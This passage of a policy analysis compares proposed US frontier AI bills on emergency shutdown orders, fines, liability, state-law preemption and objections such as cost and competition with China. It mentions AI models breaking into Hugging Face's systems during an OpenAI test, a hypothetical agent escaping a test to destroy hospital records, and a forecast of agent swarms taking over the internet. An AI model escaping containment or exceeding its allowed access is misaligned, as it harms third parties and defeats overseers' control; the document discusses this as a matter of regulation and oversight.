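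Anthropic's October draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model. This protects developers better, because the official who wants the order does not also decide whether the evidence is good enough. It can also be quick, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the danger is urgent. The bigger difficulty is that few judges know much about virology or AI, and a cautious one might refuse to shut down a product that millions of people use when the evidence is a disputed test.

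The AI Kill Switch Act has a third arrangement. Once a company had reported a covered incident, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Broadband Breakfast reported. This has an advantage over the FRONTIER Act because officials can point to an actual incident instead of having to defend a prediction. But the bill's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for a system that is out of control.

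A combination of these would work better than any one alone. The secretary could order a suspension immediately, as in the FRONTIER Act, and a judge with access to technical advisers could review the order within a week.

### The June 2026 export controls

The government has already restricted frontier models without a dedicated statute. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order on AI and security, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. It later lifted them. The order gave Commerce only a consulting role in the classified testing process, as the Brennan Center pointed out. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had the main role, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

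The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that this and other steps since April amounted to a licensing regime in practice, starkly contradicting the order's promise not to create one. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the order does not stop officials from using another law.

However, export law is a poor tool for AI safety. It lets the government require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and showing the technology to a foreign engineer in California can also count as an export. These rules can badly disrupt a laboratory with foreign staff and customers, but they do not stop an American company from using a dangerous model internally or selling it to Americans. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review, so a company that thinks officials have made a mistake can do little except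 negotiate.

The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes section 8 as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The text explicitly includes the president. Any other restriction that rests substantially on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

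If Commerce imposed the June controls because a model might soon help cause a catastrophe, this clause would have required it to use section 8 instead, with its deadlines and hearing. If it imposed them to keep a useful technology away from China, the clause would probably not have applied. Officials would therefore have a reason to describe their concerns as foreign policy.

The clause would also leave the country relying on one person, the commerce secretary, to act on a warning. If the secretary refused, the National Security Agency could not restrict the model on its own on those grounds. Even a Homeland Security order under the Kill Switch Act might fail, because the FRONTIER Act would allow other laws to authorize such restrictions only if they expressly refer to section 8. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to add that reference to the Kill Switch Act.

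### Do these powers come too late?

Critics of Anthropic's October draft objected that the government could act only against an imminent catastrophe. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) asked in its headline whether 50 people could be put at risk first, and reported complaints that the draft lets technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. This criticism is unfair because the threshold concerns the size of a predicted harm and does not require anyone to die before the government acts. The complaint about imminence is much stronger, and it applies to the FRONTIER Act too.

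Some harms give almost no warning. If a model is helping someone grow a virus, what its developer sees a week before an attack is much the same as a year before. A developer can publish a model's weights in minutes, and no order can retrieve them. If officials have to wait until the danger is close, they may get the power to act too late to prevent the harm.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of imminent catastrophic risk leaves unclear how close the harm must be before the secretary can act. The Act defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. On a literal reading, a risk is present as soon as the model exists, even if the harm is years away. That reading would let the secretary act early, but it would make "imminent" meaningless, and courts usually try to avoid such readings. Congress should choose one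 meaning, because a secretary who is unsure which applies will probably wait to act.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act covers "a serious and immediate danger", so it could be used no earlier than the emergency powers in the other bills. But the SAFE AI Act, whose draft text came out on December 2 according to Targeted News Service, would also let the commerce secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Until most of the other measures took effect, the bill would share the other bills' weakness of relying on emergency powers.

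The Food and Drug Administration can stop a clinical trial if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous. A similar rule for AI would let officials pause a release, or an expansion of internal use, until the developer finished a missing test.

The argument against early powers is that officials will misuse them. In early 2026, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. An administration that can pause any model for lack of information could prolong the pause for a company it dislikes by repeatedly requesting more. A pause order should therefore name the missing test, expire after a short time and require a judge's approval to extend. These limits would also make it easier to give officials the power before a catastrophe is close.

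### Fines and crimes

The July FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for ordinary violations, such as skipping an audit or hiding an incident, and up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fines would be twice as high, at $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Broadband Breakfast.

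These amounts are large by state standards. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* contrasted the June draft's penalty of $1 million a day, which the July bill kept, with state caps of $1 million to $3 million. One continuing violation would exceed the highest of those caps on the fourth day.

They are small next to the companies. Suppose a developer breaks one rule for 100 days and pays the maximum:

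100 × $1 million = $100 million

That is 2% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue minimum that helps define the top tier, and the leading developers earn far more.

| Company | Revenue | $100 million as a share | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible top-tier developer | $5 billion over three years | 2% | 22 days |
| Anthropic | About $9 billion a year, at the rate of late 2025 | 1.1% | 4 days |
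| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025 | 0.8% | 3 days |
| Meta | About $200 billion in 2025 | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $400 billion in 2025 | 0.025% | 2 hours |

AI revenue has grown quickly since then, so the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI are probably much smaller now.

Revenue is not quite the right comparison, because a company deciding whether to break a rule would look at what it gains by doing so. If *g* is the daily gain from the violation and *p* is the chance of having to pay, a daily fine *f* deters the company only when

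p × f > g

If a company can earn an extra $5 million a day by releasing a model before its tests are finished, and it sees a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $10 million a day to make early release unprofitable on average. A fine of $1 million a day would have an expected cost of $500,000 a day, leaving the company $4.5 million a day ahead.

The maximum fine also depends on the number of violations, and the bill does not specify how to count them. If a company's framework promises ten tests and it skips all of them, a court could find one violation or ten, so the maximum fine after 100 days would be either $100 million or $1 billion. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by letting regulators fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet would be about $12 billion. Congress could set the maximum at the daily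 amount or a share of revenue, whichever is higher.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a court can fine a company and order it to comply, and a company that ignores the order risks being held in contempt. The under secretary cannot impose a fine or go to court. Only the U.S. attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, can bring a case. If the U.S. attorney general sues over the same violation as a state, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. An administration friendly to a company could therefore protect it by filing a weak case and settling it cheaply. A judge should have to approve any such settlement after hearing from the state.

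The bill's only criminal penalties are for violating emergency orders. Anyone who willfully violates one, or willfully directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The threat of prison probably deters executives more than the $10 million daily fine, because the company's shareholders would pay the fine. An engineer who keeps a banned model running on a manager's instructions could also go to prison, which gives employees a strong reason to refuse.

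### Lawsuits by injured people

Fines go to the government, so a hospital that loses its records or a family that loses a parent would have to sue for compensation. The July FRONTIER Act gives injured people no new right to sue a developer, so they would have to rely mostly on existing state law. The only suit it creates for them is the narrow one against verifiers.

Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

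This second rule would change what a hospital has to prove if an AI agent escapes from a test and destroys $20 million of its records. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital has to prove that the developer's model did it, that the developer was careless, and that the carelessness caused the damage. Carelessness is hard to prove because the developer will bring experts to testify that its test environment met industry standards. If the SAFE AI Act makes developers liable regardless of care, the hospital would only need to show that the model caused the loss and that nobody at the developer intended it.

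The rule fits loss of control much better than misuse. A criminal who asks a model for ransomware intends the result but the developer does not, so whether the rule applies depends on whose intention matters. Holding the developer automatically liable for every crime its customers commit would be harsh, but a developer that ignored obvious signs of an attack should not escape liability just because a human gave the instructions.

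Proving which model did something can be difficult too. The developer usually holds the records, and an attacker may use three companies' models in one campaign. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from public records requests, so a victim might not know what to ask for until a court ordered the developer to hand over documents. Congress could require developers to log what their agents do and keep the logs for several years, and let courts presume that any logs a developer deleted would have hurt its case.

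Several companies may also share the blame. The communication scholar Martin Hilbert proposes tracing it through five kinds of human choice: the system's objective, its training, where and how a business deploys it, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, Hilbert considers a developer responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not predict the exact output. This is a sensible way to organize a case, but it does not determine who pays. If a court assigns 60% of the blame to the developer and 40% to a start-up that deployed the model and then went bankrupt, the victim could collect full damages from the developer in some states but only 60% in others.

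Bankruptcy is a much bigger problem for catastrophes. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths. At $13 million per death, the loss would be $13 trillion, so the expected loss to society is

0.001 × $13 trillion = $13 billion

The owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

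A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost shareholders far more than it saved them. Stricter liability would not change this, because the company already stands to lose everything it has.

Compulsory insurance can help with medium-sized disasters. An insurer that might have to pay $5 billion has reason to inspect its client's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. However, insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for frontier AI. They also rely on policyholders not all having losses at once, but one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of them on the same day. In late 2025, several insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

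Federal law partly solves this problem for nuclear power. Since 1957, it has required reactor operators to carry private insurance, and they must now also contribute to a shared fund if any reactor has a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, and in return the law caps operators' liability. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But if five companies each pledged $10 billion, the fund would cover less than 0.4% of a $13 trillion loss.

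Under another approach, which the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024, courts would add punitive damages when a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger harm, which the company could never have paid for. The developer would then pay while it still had money and the potential victims were still alive. This approach might apply to cases like the Hugging Face breach. But the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, so a near miss that caused $1 million of damage would usually cost the company less than $11 million in total. Congress could set higher damages by statute, but the government would still have to stop a model before it caused harm too large for any company to pay for.

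## How federal law would affect state law

People injured by an AI model would sue mostly under state law, and the only binding safety rules written specifically for American frontier developers are also state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law. Congress could replace these laws, leave them alone, or set a national minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors now disagree about which option to choose.

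### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California enacted an AI safety law on its second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have made developers test these systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and would have let the state attorney general sue if someone used a model to cause harm. Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that Elon Musk supported the bill and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. The Stanford professor Andrew Ng objected that companies selling a general-purpose technology could not know what the bill required of them. Gov. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

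A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on what developers publish and report. New York and Illinois followed the same approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table is based mainly on comparisons by FPF and Tam.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois's SB 315 |
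|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Shared duties | Safety framework for large developers; transparency and incident reports for all frontier developers | Same | Same |
| Additional duties | Whistleblower protections | Large developers file ownership and business details with the state | Yearly independent audit, ownership filings and whistleblower protections |
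| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Enforcement so far | No publicly known penalty | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

It is too early to know how strictly any state will enforce its law, but The Paypers reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers.

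More states may follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, plans to reintroduce a frontier AI bill that failed this year.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute. Without one, courts still find preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones.

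A federal law can set a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which stops them. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. Airline law is an example of a ceiling. Since 1978, Congress has barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, even where federal law sets no price.

A federal law might give AI developers 72 hours to report an incident while a state law requires a report within 24. If the federal law is a floor, developers have to meet the state's deadline as well, but if it is a ceiling, the state cannot enforce its deadline.

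### The December 2025 executive order

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365 to try to limit state AI laws without a new statute.

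The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the Commerce Department was to list these laws. A draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name, according to IAPP.

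The order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Since no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models, there is little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

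As of late November, no court had ruled on the administration's theory. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but in May Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law before any judge ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

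Political pressure may have been more effective. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

### Three versions of the federal clause

The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had the broadest wording. Section 121 would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, regardless of the model's size or the kind of risk. "Development" meant what a developer does before release, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced general laws, as well as rules about what happens at or after release.

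That line is hard to draw. FPF thought a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one requiring changes to a chatbot's training might not. DLA Piper noted that the clause could displace all three frontier laws. The bar and the draft's requirement for independent audits would both have expired after three years.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the clause, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought it was worse than nothing because it preempted so much state law.

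The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for businesses that merely use AI, protections for children, and states' rules for their own purchases. These changes won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

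The July clause is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. The word "new" is unclear. The three existing laws would survive if it means duties that a state adopts after the federal Act passes, but much of their content would not if it means duties that the federal Act does not impose. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, the clause is aimed at the three laws, which supports the second reading, but Congress should settle the point in the text.

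The bar on state incident reporting rules is much broader than the Act's own reporting duties, because it covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", not just a frontier model. For example, a state could not require the developer of a small biology model to report a theft of the model's weights, even though the Act itself would not require a report.

The clause might still let a state set safety standards, such as a rule that every frontier model must have a working shutdown system, because such a rule does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reporting. But the state could not require an outside audit of the system or make the developer publish its test results, so it would struggle to tell whether developers were complying. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they also fall outside those three areas.

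Trahan's November outline would change the clause to set a federal minimum. It would override weaker state laws but leave "more protective" ones in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. The full text is still to come, according to Targeted News Service.

The federal statute will need to say how to compare a state law with its own requirements. Suppose federal law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while a state allows ten days but also requires reports of failed attempts to steal model weights. The state law is weaker on timing but stronger on coverage. Comparing the laws one requirement at a time would preserve the stricter rule on each point, so the federal deadline would apply to incidents that both laws cover and the state deadline to failed thefts. A court that compared the laws as a whole might throw out the entire state law or keep all of it.

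### A state rule requiring approval before release

Suppose California barred developers from releasing a frontier model in the state until a state office had approved the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Each version of the federal clause would treat this law differently.

| Version | Could California enforce the rule? | For how long would the bar last? |
|---|---|---|
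| June draft | Probably not, though the state would have an argument | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| July FRONTIER Act | No | Until Congress changed the law |
| Trahan's November outline | Probably yes | No bar on stricter rules |

Under the June draft, a developer would argue that California was regulating the decision whether a model is safe enough to release, which the draft counts as development. California would reply that its rule applies to the release itself, and that the draft protects state laws on the "deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI products. The developer's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the state would be taking over a decision that the draft's definition of development explicitly includes.

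The July bill is much clearer. It bars states from requiring any "approval as a condition of" releasing a model if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. California could still require approval of a chatbot for reasons specific to protecting children.

Under the November outline, the rule should survive because the federal bill has no approval requirement and California's would be stricter. Developers could still challenge it on other grounds, such as by arguing that one state may not burden the national market. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pork came from other states.

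Hashim and colleagues report that the newer licensing proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would not override stronger state laws either. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a developer might therefore need both federal and Californian approval.

### The case for a single national rule

A developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Texas. If California delayed approval of a model by three months, the company might delay the release everywhere, and voters in the other 49 states would have had no say. When the June draft came out, Rep. Houchin warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could put the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

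Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also concerns state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it provides little information about the cost of three similar laws for the largest developers.

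That cost is probably small today but could grow. Suppose each state's law costs a developer $1 million a year, and the developer has $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer under the state laws. Three laws would cost it 0.6% of its revenue, and fifty would cost 10%.

Expertise is a better argument for national rules. A state office cannot normally see classified information about weapons or foreign hackers, and few states could hire a team able to test a frontier model. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

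### The case for letting states go further

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the federal bill's history gives that view some support. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does. The July bill cut this to 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois. The sponsors may not have copied those states, but if the ten-year moratorium had passed in 2025, they might have had no state frontier laws to learn from.

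States can also act when Congress fails to pass legislation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for technology accountability over the past two decades. Fiefia said of a three-year bar on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill's bar would last until Congress repealed it, and Congress might not return to the subject for a long time.

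Section 9 of the July bill has no delayed start date, so the bar would apply as soon as the Act became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before the federal ones began.

Some companies would permanently avoid having to publish a safety framework. Suppose a developer of a frontier model earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. All three state laws would require it to publish a framework. The July bill would not, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion, and section 9 would stop the states from requiring one.

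The federal Act would be stronger than the state laws in how it treats stolen weights and continuing violations, but those advantages depend on enforcement. If a future administration blocked state cases by filing weak ones, states could not use their own laws instead.

Congress could remove much of the duplication without setting a ceiling on state rules. SB 53 already lets California's emergency services office accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A federal law could create a single form that goes to the federal government and every state that wants it. If Congress still chose to set a ceiling, it should override each state duty only once the matching federal duty is operating, and only for companies the federal duty covers.

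## Objections to a federal safety statute

Some opponents doubt that any government should write AI safety rules, a broader objection than the preemption dispute over which government should write them. The most powerful of these opponents is President Trump, who wrote on September 14, 2026, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for slower AI development two days earlier.

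WLRN reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei. The wider industry is divided, however. Two technology trade groups, BSA and ITI, supported the June draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Hendrix. A third, NetChoice, attacked the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

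### Compliance costs and innovation

Writing safety reports takes time that engineers could spend improving models, and a law can also discourage projects that nobody ever hears about. There seems to be no published estimate of what the FRONTIER Act would cost developers. CCIA's $600 billion figure is an estimate of what the government would gain from overriding state AI laws, not of those costs.

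A rough calculation can at least show which assumptions matter. The table below assumes $500,000 per employee, as before. It also assumes one compliance employee for the smallest developer, ten plus a $2 million audit for the smallest large developer, and 100 plus $50 million in outside fees for each very large developer.

| Developer | Yearly compliance cost | Yearly AI spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
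| Trains one model just above 10^26 operations | $500,000 | $140 million | 0.4% |
| Smallest large developer | $7 million | $333 million | 2.1% |
| Smallest very large developer | $100 million | $3.3 billion | 3% |
| Very large developer spending $30 billion a year | $100 million | $30 billion | 0.3% |

The first row uses the cost of a single training run at the chip price assumed earlier. The next two rows use the Act's minimum spending for each tier, divided over three years.

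These costs look affordable, but regulators have badly underestimated compliance costs before. After the Enron scandal, Congress made public companies check their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected this to cost about $91,000 per company, but a 2005 survey of 217 companies found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The real error was smaller than these figures suggest, because the official estimate left out auditors' fees and the surveyed companies were unusually large. Still, if the table's estimates are too low by a factor of ten, compliance would take 30% of the AI budget of the smallest developer classed as very large.

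The cost estimates in the table may also be too high, because much of the cost would not be new. Large developers already test their models and publish safety frameworks, partly because California requires it.

Delaying a model's release could easily cost a developer more than the paperwork. The July FRONTIER Act has no waiting period before release, but the American AI Security Act would allow a government review of up to 60 days. If a new model would earn an extra $10 million a day, a 60-day delay would cost $600 million, or six times the assumed yearly compliance cost. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to licensing than to audits and incident reports.

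Having no statute also hurts companies and their customers. When the government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of its newest models, the company withdrew them from everyone to avoid breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A law that let officials restrict a single dangerous use would probably have harmed Anthropic and its customers less.

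### Competition with China

Trump said of the campaign against AI and data centers that "the only one that is happy about it is China." The serious version of his argument is that leadership in AI brings military and economic power, so even a modest delay could be dangerous if the race with China is close.

If compliance took 3% of a developer's resources and slowed its progress by the same proportion, the developer would lose about 11 days a year. Rodriguez estimated the American lead at six and a half months, or about 200 days. At that rate, the lead would disappear in roughly 18 years. If compliance took 30%, it would disappear in less than two. Both figures assume that Chinese developers keep their present pace and that American progress depends only on resources. On these numbers, the China objection is weak against the July FRONTIER Act unless compliance takes many times more resources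 than expected. The objection is much stronger against a long pause or a cap on capability growth.

Chinese developers also face regulation, although Trump claims in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) that President Xi had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI." Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules, and many of them must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, a model should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions in a test set and no more than 5% of the acceptable ones.

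China's pre-release rules for AI mostly concern political control and other unwanted content, and a developer can meet them without showing that its model is safe from catastrophic misuse. They also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A strict American rule on internal use could therefore restrict American laboratories at a stage when China leaves its own largely unregulated. This is a fair argument for making such a rule easy to comply with, but China's experience also suggests that a country can require checks before release and still have a strong AI industry.

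Trump also complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because of American permitting rules. Moving abroad might help a company avoid those rules, but not the FRONTIER Act, which covers foreign developers that do business in the United States.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company would gain a lot from beating its Chinese rivals, wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He wants the government to help with international coordination, which is the only way to slow both countries.

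### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Trump asked when, "in the History of Business," industry leaders had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." They seldom do, but they have often supported rules that hurt their competitors more. Philip Morris, for example, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand.

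European privacy law provides some evidence that this can happen in technology. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The market for those vendors also became about 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded by the end of that year.

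That regulation applied to companies of nearly every size, whereas the money thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties. A new company could grow considerably before it had to hire a compliance team.

Mid-sized challengers have a stronger objection. In the table above, the smallest company that counts as a large developer spends about six times as large a share of its budget on compliance as a company spending $30 billion a year. A company that became a large developer after the Act had been in force for a year would have 90 days to publish a framework, arrange an audit and register. Congress could give such a company a year instead and provide a standard framework to adapt.

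Large companies may do more damage by weakening the rules. According to CSIS, the New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have required outside evaluations of models, but that requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law. Hashim thought Anthropic's October draft read like "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns" and worried that it could forestall stronger regulation later.

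Support from large developers does not by itself count against a rule. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits, and both groups may be right. Trump has financial interests of his own. His 2026 financial disclosures show he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

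His claim of a "SICK conspiracy" also fits poorly with public opinion. Hendrix reported that in an Annenberg survey from early 2026, before most of that year's incidents, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Is it too soon to regulate?

Congress could misjudge which dangers will arise and write detailed rules for the wrong ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed. Trump thinks existing law is enough because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

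The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more careful version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defenses, than restrict AI to prevent disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. But they favor policies that gather evidence about AI's risks, so their argument counts against licensing much more than against incident reporting.

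In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes to skeptics that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might well have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. He now thinks "the risks are clearly here" and wants mandatory tests modeled on aviation safety, with government power to block models that fail.

Amodei's case is strongest for hacking, where models have attacked real companies and beaten AISI's hardest test network. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, although it used models from mid-2025. On loss of control, he wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, but the July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for only a small part of that forecast. Congress could reasonably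 impose strict security and containment rules now and wait for more evidence before requiring a license for every new model.

Existing criminal law does not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face well. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer without permission. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the models cannot be prosecuted. Victims can sue for negligence, but only after they have been harmed.

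Charlie Bullock answers the objection that a statute would be premature by arguing that the government needs time to prepare. In Bullock's view, AI may become a grave national security problem within a few years, and only the federal government could then regulate it competently. An agency cannot acquire the necessary experts within months, so Bullock argues that Congress should start building one before it knows exactly which rules it will need. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, similarly said that a statute is "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

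The long schedule in the July FRONTIER Act supports Bullock's argument. By the earlier estimate, the first verifier's report would arrive about two and a half years after enactment. If Congress waited until a disaster in January 2028 and passed the same bill that month, the report would arrive in mid-2030. Congress could limit the cost of starting early by making the more expensive duties expire after a few years unless renewed. The June draft did this for its audits, but the July bill has no expiry date.

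### Catastrophic risk and present harms

A law about disasters that kill more than 50 people at once offers very little to people losing work to AI or to families who have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. The American Action Forum noted that even the broad June draft gave comparatively little attention to children's safety, privacy and intellectual property. The Washington Examiner reported that the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers."

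The best argument for this objection is that Congress has limited time and passes few technology laws, and members who have voted for an "AI safety" bill may feel that they have dealt with AI. Talk of catastrophe can also suit developers better than talk of bad advice to lonely teenagers, because a product that might end civilization sounds impressive.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is better evidence about public concern than about Congress, where a committee that works on one bill has less time for others.

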